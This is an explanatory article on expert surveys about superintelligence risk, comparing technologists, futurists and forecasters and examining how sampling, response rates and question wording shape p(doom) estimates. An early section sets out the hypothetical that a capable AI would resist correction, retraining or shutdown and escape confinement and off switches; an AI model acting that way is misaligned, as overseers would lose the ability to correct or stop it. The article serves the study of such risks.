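# Expert surveys on the risk of superintelligence, and how technologists and futurists differ

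## Superintelligence, control, and the groups who are asked about them

Since the early 1970s, researchers have asked experts whether machines more capable than people could escape human control, and how likely that is. The answers have never converged, and they vary with the wording of the question and the respondent's occupation. People who build AI systems, people who study the long-run future and people with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give different estimates and different reasons for them.

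Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold, met by AI that can do most or all intellectual work about as well as people. Survey designers often avoid both terms and instead refer to human-level AI as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define anew in each questionnaire. The meaning of "superintelligence" also varies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) applies the term both to a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and to one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

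An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People informally call the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe their "p(doom)". Controllability is whether people could correct, restrain or shut down an AI system much more capable than they are. Experts use the word "control" loosely. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) collects more than thirty published definitions of the control problem. Some require that machines stay strictly under human command, others only that they behave roughly as their operators intend, and a few require only good outcomes. Two respondents can therefore agree on every fact about superintelligence and still disagree about whether it is "controllable".

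The fear of losing control starts with the problem that developers cannot write down everything people care about, so a system may end up with a goal they did not intend. A system that plans well will achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running and gains resources, and worse if someone switches it off or retrains it. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, even if nobody built in a wish to survive. Engineers can fix this in a weak system, but they may fail if the system plans better than its overseers. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that humanity could not then regain control. Yampolskiy sets out two kinds of proposed defence. Engineers can limit what the system is able to do, with confinement, off switches and tripwires, or they can try to shape what it wants. He reports general agreement that limits on ability are at best temporary, so lasting control would depend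 mostly on shaping what the system wants.

Many experts reject some link in this chain. Amadori and colleagues describe one camp that expects superintelligence soon and assumes its operators will stay in control of it, so this camp sees the danger in who builds it first. Another camp expects AI to take over much of the work humans do but never to become powerful enough to overturn the existing order.

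### Technologists, futurists and superforecasters

A technologist builds AI systems or publishes technical research on them. A futurist's work or main interest is the long-run future. Futurists include foresight consultants, scholars of existential risk, and transhumanists, who hope to extend human capacities through technology. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and most are neither technologists nor futurists by trade.

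The labels "technologist" and "futurist" overlap a good deal. A safety researcher at an AI company is a technologist because she runs experiments on models, but she runs them to prevent a catastrophe that may be years away, which is a futurist's concern. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who writes about the fate of humanity under superintelligence. Company heads and eminent scientists also make long-range forecasts. Amadori and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the possibility of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as soon as 2026 or 2027, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who put superhuman intelligence 5 to 20 years away with 95% confidence. One contributor to *Being Human in 2035*, a collection of expert opinion from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, is listed as an "educational technology pioneer,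 futurist, technical author and consultant".

Anyone who divides respondents into technologists and futurists has to decide where to put people who fit both groups, such as AI safety researchers, and that decision can change the result. If safety researchers worry more than others in AI, counting them as technologists produces a smaller gap between the groups than counting them as futurists.

### Five ways of asking

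In a probability survey, the organisers send one questionnaire to everyone on a list, or to a random part of it, and ask for dates or percentages. The list, called the sampling frame, might include every author at a set of conferences. Of the five formats, only this one can describe a whole profession, and only if non-respondents think much like respondents. If they don't, the result suffers from non-response bias. Small changes of wording can also move the answers (a framing effect), and a percentage doesn't explain the reasoning behind it. Müller and Bostrom sent such a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The largest recent example, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, which is a different skill from forecasting.

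Canvassing means inviting selected experts to comment, without claiming that they represent anyone else. For *Being Human in 2035*, a canvassing it calls "nonscientific", the Imagining the Digital Future Center wrote to more than 2,000 people and let them pass the link on; 301 answered at least one question and 191 gave a written response. The center invited more than 4,000 experts to its next canvassing, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), and 386 responded, according to The Center Square, a news service. Canvassings are a good source of arguments in the respondents' own words, but their percentages describe only the people who replied.

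A Delphi study runs in rounds, in which experts answer questions, see how the rest of the group answered, and may then revise their answers. This shows whether a disagreement persists once people know about it, but it cannot easily separate persuasion from the wish to conform, and the results depend heavily on who is on the panel. AI researchers were early subjects of the method. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) used a Delphi study to collect experts' opinions on when hypothetical AI products would reach prototype and market, and on whether their effects would be desirable.

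Forecasting tournaments also score their participants, who assign probabilities to many questions with fixed closing dates that the organisers later check against events. The resulting record of accuracy covers short-range questions. Forecasts about the year 2100 cannot be scored for decades, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be scored because no one would be left to do it. The case for trusting good forecasters on existential risk therefore assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

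Finally, interviewers can ask people why they hold their views. This can reveal that someone misunderstood the question, or identify a crux, which is a question whose answer would change the person's mind about the larger dispute. But interviewers reach few people, their prompts influence what people say, and even a hundred interviews don't reliably show how opinion divides across a field.

### Michie's poll, 1972–73

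The first known poll to include a question on machine takeover came from within the field of AI. Donald Michie, a wartime code breaker at Bletchley Park, directed the machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. In June 1972 he and nine other men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their research. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. Only one panel member, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came from outside the field. Michie's reading list included an essay on the first "ultraintelligent machine" by the statistician I. J. Good, a close friend from Bletchley, who had raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant. The group listed dangers that included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", computer aids for "political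 megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence. It then signed a noncommittal joint conclusion. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought it "too early to speculate".

Michie gave the participants a questionnaire on the first day and again on the last. Later that year he gave the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Powell's archival work establishes that Michie ran this poll himself, which an older summary, AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, had left open. Michie published the results in *Nature* as *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), warning that without an objective basis "it is only possible to record samples of subjective opinion".

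About half of those who replied to Michie's survey rated the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines as "negligible". Most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie printed no counts for this question, so any exact percentage is a guess.

The counts for his question on timing do survive. Stuart, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, lists them by the number of years the experts expected to pass before a computer showed intelligence at adult human level:

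| Years until human-level machine intelligence | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 20 |
| More than 50 | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was further off than the median in almost every later survey, and that she knew of no other survey on the subject in the next three decades.

Of the 63 people who answered the question on timing, 46 put human-level machines at least fifty years away, but about half of those who answered the question on takeover thought the risk was more than negligible. Most of the concern therefore cannot have come from expecting such machines soon. Most respondents also expected machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life, so the concern did not come from general pessimism either.

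The poll has obvious weaknesses. "Substantial" could mean a chance of one in twenty or one in two, and "ultimate" sets no date. The poll also offers no comparison with people outside computing, because Michie had consulted hardly any of them. After the meeting, the director of Villa Serbelloni remarked that what the group "badly needed" was social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. The disagreement about takeover recorded in 1972 was therefore among technologists themselves.

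### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

By 2009 a group of leading technologists was describing the same disagreement as one between themselves and outsiders. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, included reviewing concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". They mentioned Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and the "singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who held that progress towards such machines was inevitable.

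The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them prominent AI researchers. Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Thomas Dietterich were known for machine learning, Sebastian Thrun for self-driving cars, and Barbara Grosz for work on language and collaboration. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, came closest to being an outsider. The panel assessed the futurists' ideas without including a leading futurist such as Vinge or Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the singularity. The members conferred by email and telephone for several months, then most of them met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

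*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, an interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), described the panel as "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". One subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to nearer problems such as privacy and criminal uses of AI. The report also recommended more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was.

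"Radical" in this report covers both utopia and ruin. Horvitz and Selman grouped Kurzweil's hopes with the fear of rebellious robots because both assume an enormous change. The disagreement was about how much AI would change the world, so futurists who expected the singularity to be wonderful were on the same side as those who expected it to be fatal.

The report is fairly weak evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2009. It records no vote and no probabilities, and two chairs summarised the views of a panel that their own society had convened. They also wrote when the field was moving slowly and researchers openly called its progress somewhat disappointing. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their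 minds, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes a sharper complaint, citing the panel as an example of the scepticism it criticises. Yampolskiy argues that skill in building AI is not skill in judging its safety, just as an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. The point is fair, but it does not establish that specialists in AI risk judge it better. Many of them chose the subject because they were already worried, and Yampolskiy himself holds that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled.

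### Few surveys record who is a futurist

Few surveys allow a comparison of how technologists and futurists answer the same question, because few record whether a respondent is a futurist. Surveys of AI researchers exclude most futurists by design. Elon University's canvassings invite both groups but publish a single set of percentages for everyone. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has published a proposal for a Delphi study of AI timelines that would draw its participants from more than one group.

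AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts published predictions of human-level AI by the occupation of the person who made them. For predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2031 among futurists, 2033 among researchers working specifically on AGI, 2051 among other AI researchers, and 2101 among everyone else. The futurists' median was thus only two years from that of the AGI researchers, while the two groups of AI researchers differed by eighteen years. But the "futurist" and "everyone else" categories together contain only twelve people, according to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, and the predictions are public statements made over more than a decade by people who chose to speak up. The predictions also cover only dates. Comparing technologists with futurists on risk and control requires combining separate samples of people who were asked different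 questions in different years.

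## How the choice of respondents shapes the result

Organisers build a sampling frame in steps, and they lose people at each one. They first decide whose opinion they want, such as that of "AI researchers". No register of AI researchers exists, so they use an approximate list, such as the authors at a conference. They remove duplicates, find e-mail addresses, and write either to everyone or to a random selection. Only some people reply, and the published percentages describe only those who do.

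One of Müller and Bostrom's four groups was the most-cited scientists in AI. To reach them, they took the 100 most-cited authors in Microsoft Academic Search, replaced those who had died with living authors, and searched the web for addresses. The database counted citations from all years, which favours long careers, so someone who had begun publishing on neural networks in 2010 had little chance of being included. The people on the list were older than the average academic, and many were American.

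### Five kinds of list

Large surveys usually start from lists of conference authors, who qualify by publishing technical work, whatever they think about superintelligence. This leaves out engineers who don't publish and most futurists. The results also depend on which conferences are included. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts approached authors from leading AI venues, but Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the main conferences on AI and ethics were still missing. Mitchell was invited to take part but ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who e-mail to ask her for more work.

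Selecting respondents by citation counts or honours produces a short list of eminent people. AAAI, for instance, names researchers as fellows for contributions that usually span at least ten years. Surveying the ordinary members of a scientific society brings in less prominent researchers, but often from a single country.

People attend events on subjects that interest them, so a poll of attendees starts with a group that has partly sorted itself by opinion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of the audience at a Harvard event with a talk arguing that AI poses an existential risk. Only some of the roughly 180 attendees answered. Their median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question. The wording may explain part of that gap, since the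 Harvard question told people to assume that AI development would continue largely unimpeded.

When organisers invite people personally, the sample depends on whom they know. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence and received 888 replies from people AI Impacts describes as "friends" of an unspecified kind. A large number of replies does not remove the bias if they all come from one circle. Letting experts nominate themselves carries a similar risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risk, warns that volunteers for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts.

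According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), expert surveys may also be biased by including too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The two biases don't necessarily cancel out, because they concern different things. A person can be very optimistic about what AI will be able to do and, for that reason, afraid of what it will do to people. Müller and Bostrom found this combination at conferences on artificial general intelligence.

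### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to about 550 people. Besides the most-cited scientists, these included members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers; attendees of a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI; and attendees of two linked conferences on AGI in Oxford in December 2012. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted both Oxford conferences. The answers date from 2012 and 2013, although the paper appeared in a book in 2016 and one copy is dated 2025.

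The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. They then estimated the chance that superintelligence, defined as machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions, would follow within 30 years of HLMI. Finally, they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

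| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance by (median) | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "Extremely bad" outcome (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thessaloniki philosophy conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Oxford AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited scientists | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
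| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The last column gives the average probability that each group assigned to catastrophe, so the 24% is the AGI attendees' average estimate, not the share of them who expected one.

The groups' median dates for HLMI are within ten years of each other, but they disagreed much more about what would come next. The typical AGI attendee thought superintelligence would almost certainly follow within 30 years, while the typical most-cited scientist gave it a 50% chance. AGI attendees also gave catastrophe three times the probability that the most-cited scientists did.

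The figure for "all experts" therefore depends heavily on how many AGI attendees are among them. They made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, probably because they knew the organisers and had heard the poll announced at the meeting. Counting every respondent equally, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome is:

(43 × 18 + 72 × 24 + 26 × 6 + 29 × 8) ÷ 170 = 2,890 ÷ 170 = 17.0%

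This is slightly below the published 18%, a difference that rounding and skipped answers could explain. If each group counts equally, however large it is, the result falls:

(18 + 24 + 6 + 8) ÷ 4 = 14%

Weighting the groups by the number of people invited gives 11.9%, because the Greek association had the most invitees and a low estimate. The most-cited scientists alone give 8%. The same answers can thus produce a headline figure of 17%, 14%, 12% or 8%, depending on how the groups are weighted. None of these is the correct figure for "experts", since no real population contains the four groups in any of these proportions. The paper's best-known claim, that experts see about a one in three chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome, also depends on the choice of respondents. The most-cited scientists put that chance at 21%, or about one in five.

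It is harder to say whether the gap separates technologists from futurists. Müller and Bostrom contrast two "theoretical" groups, the attendees of the Thessaloniki and Oxford conferences, with two "technical" ones. Averaged over respondents, the theoretical groups gave catastrophe a 22% probability and the technical groups 7%. But Müller and Bostrom also write that the vast majority of the Oxford attendees did technical work. If those attendees count as technical, the gap nearly disappears, with the technical average at 17% and the Thessaloniki average at 18%. The blog Slate Star Codex instead said that Müller and Bostrom had oversampled "weird futurist conferences". Nobody asked the attendees how they would describe themselves. The Thessaloniki attendees were not obviously futurists either, as many of them doubted large claims about progress in AI.

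Critics of the survey preferred to ask more eminent people. In March 2016, AAAI sent its fellows a single question on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI: when will we achieve superintelligence? AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of the 193 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni argued from this that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity.

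In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. He and Dafoe also re-examined the responses of the most-cited scientists in Müller and Bostrom's data. More than half of those who replied had given a probability of at least 15% to a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. The objection to Etzioni's question seems decisive, but the evidence about the most eminent researchers is weaker because it comes from 29 people.

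### What the people who did not reply might think

Suppose that 29 of 100 people reply to a survey and half of those who reply hold some view. The share of all 100 who hold it could be anywhere from 14.5%, if none of the other 71 do, to 85.5%, if all of them do. The replies alone cannot narrow this range, however carefully the organisers worded the question.

In any survey with a response rate *r*, where a share *p* of respondents hold the view, the true share among everyone asked lies between *r* × *p* and *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*). The width of this range is the share of people who did not reply. It was 35 percentage points for the AGI attendees, 51 for Thessaloniki, 71 for the most-cited scientists and 90 for the Greek association. For Etzioni's fellows, 75% of respondents expected superintelligence at some point, but the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 90%.

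A narrower estimate requires an assumption about the 71 people who did not respond. If between 30% and 70% of them hold the view in the first example, the true share lies between 36% and 64%. If the 29 respondents are effectively a random sample of the hundred, the best estimate is 50%, with a margin of sampling error of about 15 points either way. Most reports of expert surveys rely on this last assumption without stating it.

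The gap between the AGI attendees and the most-cited scientists holds up fairly well, even though the extreme ranges are very wide. If all 39 AGI attendees who didn't reply had given catastrophe a probability of zero, the average for all 111 attendees would be 15.6%. For the hundred most-cited scientists to reach the same average, the 71 who didn't reply would have to give it a probability of nearly 19%, more than twice the figure given by those who did. That could be true, but only if the attendees who didn't reply were completely unworried and the scientists who didn't reply were unusually worried.

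Müller and Bostrom expected their sample to be biased towards concern, since people who find the whole idea confused would not bother to reply. One such non-respondent, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI and a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To learn what others thought, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the Thessaloniki and most-cited groups and pressed them by e-mail. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's average and median, which gave no support to the worry that non-respondents expected it later. But three people are too few to settle the matter, and the 25 who still refused may be the ones who most resembled Dreyfus. The comparison also covered only dates, not the chance of catastrophe.

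The invitation may have put some people off. Müller and Bostrom kept terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the questionnaire because those terms would associate it with particular opinions. But their e-mail to the most-cited scientists said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and a sceptic could guess the book's argument from its title. Later surveys can do somewhat better. Organisers who know details such as the seniority and location of everyone on their list can check whether those characteristics affect who replies, but they cannot do the same for opinions of superintelligence, which they don't know in advance.

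### Surveys at AGI conferences

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports an earlier survey of AGI conference attendees, 21 people at AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009. All but four were actively doing AI research, and six were doctoral students. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be taken for a human. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the median dates as 2020 for a 10% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance, and notes that the participants were probably highly selected for optimism about timing.

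The participants agreed much less about danger. The organisers asked for the probability of an outcome bad for humanity if the first machine to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), reports that four people put it above 60% whoever built the machine, while most gave different answers for different builders. Several feared the machine itself, and others feared what its owners would do with it. The range of the 21 participants' answers is much more informative than an average would be. The answers also show that some people building AI were strongly concerned about it in the same year that the AAAI panel attributed radical views to futurists and science-fiction authors.

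Three years earlier, a poll at Dartmouth College's AI@50 conference had produced very different dates. The 2006 conference brought together many prominent AI researchers, including the surviving participants of the field's founding meeting in 1956. Müller and Bostrom obtained the unpublished votes. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of 123 voters said more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that their own results broadly "concur" with this poll, since in both a significant number of people expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. At Dartmouth, fewer than one in five voters did. The two polls seem to disagree, although some of the difference arises because the Dartmouth question was more demanding than a Turing test.

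When polls use different questions, their results may differ because of the questions rather than the respondents. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, largely avoided this problem by using the same questionnaire at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were mainstream conferences in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The third was a joint meeting on human-level AI in Prague that included that year's AGI conference. They approached attendees at random and received 119 complete replies from Stockholm and 45 from Prague. Without mentioning AGI, they asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do.

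The Prague attendees expected every milestone sooner than the Stockholm attendees did, and were more certain of their dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression to compare people with the same type of job, region and gender. If the regression used natural logarithms, the Prague attendees' estimates of the time until AI can do 90% or 99% of human tasks were roughly half as long as the Stockholm attendees'. For 50% of tasks, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People's dates depended more on which conference they attended than on whether they were students, academics, engineers or company founders, which made no clear difference.

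Conference, job, region and gender together accounted for only 6% to 16% of the variation in the dates respondents gave. Most of the disagreement was among similar respondents at the same conference.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 replies at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, from about 41% of those attending. The respondents included philosophers, computer scientists, AI and robotics researchers, and people from business. Many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between the professional groups in the outcomes they expected. One explanation is that such a conference attracts people with similar views, whatever their profession. But some groups had as few as six members, so the survey could have detected only very large differences. Sandberg and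 Bostrom advised taking the results of a self-selected group "with a large grain of salt".

### Predictions sorted by who made them

When AI Impacts sorted public predictions by who made them, the median dates for futurists and AGI researchers were close together, and much earlier than the median for other AI researchers. These medians come from few predictions, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, had commissioned a collection of 95 predictions. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and other unsuitable entries, added some new ones and ended up with 65. Those made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people.

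The data record each prediction as a single year, the year by which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. People rarely state predictions that way. Someone who agrees that human-level AI will exist by 2060 is recorded as predicting 2060, even if they privately expect it by 2030. The recorded dates therefore depend partly on what people happened to be discussing.

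The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is better supported than the futurists' position. AI Impacts reported in 2015 that about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher. Alexander Kruel's interviews show an even wider gap, with medians of 2031 for AGI researchers and 2062 for other AI researchers, but they aren't independent confirmation because the collection includes them. The futurists' position rests on six people. Among predictions made before 2000, the order is reversed, with a median of 1988 for seven AI researchers and 2031 for eight futurists. This is probably because most of those AI researchers made their predictions in the field's early decades.

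People who volunteer predictions also differ from people who answer surveys. When AI Impacts compared published predictions with surveys of similar groups, the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later. Someone with a startling forecast has more reason to publish it than someone who expects little to happen for a century.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* extends the argument to the choice of career. People who believe that AI will advance quickly are more likely to go into AI research, and those who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on AGI. They would then forecast early dates even if their work taught them nothing about timing. AI Impacts suggests that the bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts, which is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers. The guess is reasonable, but it assumes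 that no other bias acts in the opposite direction, and AGI researchers may know something that the others do not.

The "other" category is even less stable. In the AI Impacts collection, this group gave the latest dates of all. In a survey by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, non-experts gave earlier dates than experts. Two groups of experts, with 200 and 101 replies, gave medians of 2065 and 2061 for a 50% chance of HLMI. The non-experts, 548 people who had been reading an online article about a poker-playing AI, gave a median of 2039. Neither these readers nor the six people in the AI Impacts group, who chose to comment on the future of AI, are typical of the public.

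One person at AI Impacts did most of the work of sorting people into groups, quickly, from personal knowledge and web searches. AI Impacts conceded that whether he saw someone as a futurist may have depended on how confident that person sounded about futuristic technology. If so, some people were classed as futurists partly because they gave early dates, which makes the finding that futurists give early dates partly circular. Organisers can avoid this by fixing the groups before anyone answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, but has no separate group for futurists.

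## What AI researchers say, and how the wording of the question changes it

In a widely quoted result from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the median AI researcher gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For many questions, her team randomly assigns respondents to different versions, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

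### Four rounds, three sets of results

In the summer of 2022, the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 738 replies, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023, they tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at those two conferences, at three others or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working e-mail addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The 2016 round had a somewhat higher response rate, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer criticism of the method. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of the 2022 and 2023 rounds. It circulated as a preprint from January 2024 and was published in a journal in October 2025.

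AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results of the 2024 round. When AlexChalk asked for newer surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". That October she still said they were "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, relied on the 2023 round for AI researchers' timelines. The newest published figures in the series are therefore more than three years old.

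### Who took part

In 2023, 58% of respondents put the probability of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at 5% or more. Because 15% of the people invited replied, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9% to 94%, depending on how the others would have answered. Judging whether the respondents are typical of AI researchers depends on what else the team could learn about them.

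The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but it named some of the organisers and linked to past surveys, so a curious recipient could have guessed that there would be questions about risk. It also offered $50, because people offered payment in a small trial had been substantially more likely to reply. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 492 left without answering anything. About 95% of the rest reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried.

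The team then looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as invitees overall. The survey therefore under-represents industry researchers, who include many of the people building the most capable systems. The industry researchers who replied gave the same 5% median for extinction as the academics, and seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

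The best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, also gave extinction or something similar a median probability of 5%. Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave 9%. Thinking about the subject may have made this group more worried, or they may have thought about it more because they were already worried.

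One of the paper's tables shows a much larger gap on extremely bad outcomes, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving them a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the data, because the two groups would account for nearly all the respondents who gave 10% or more, leaving almost none among the several hundred who had thought a moderate amount.

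The opposite bias is harder to check, because people who dislike the whole subject may refuse to take part. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace suggests, from what she calls a tiny informal poll, that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents. If all of those objectors would have given an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of the people invited would still have given it at least 5%. That is a narrow majority, so the median would still be at least 5%.

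### Four questions about catastrophe

Every respondent received two questions about the worst outcomes. For the first, the team told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent received one of three versions of the second question. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

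| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | In a chart only | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

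Most of these figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal version shows the means for the three extinction questions only as bars in a chart, so the 16.2% comes second-hand from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* and the 14.4% from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities.

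Any catastrophe that results from failing to control AI is also one that AI causes, so a consistent person should give the general question at least as high a probability as the control question. Yet the median answer doubled from 5% to 10% when the question mentioned control. The difference in answers was smaller than this doubling suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the respondents choose 10% or more. That share rose from 47% to 51%, a difference that chance could produce in samples of this size. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when only 149 and 162 people answered, so there may be a small real effect, possibly because naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

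Fewer people put the risk at 10% or more on the 100-year question than on the general question, as logic requires. The drop was small, which suggests that most respondents who feared a catastrophe expected it within a century.

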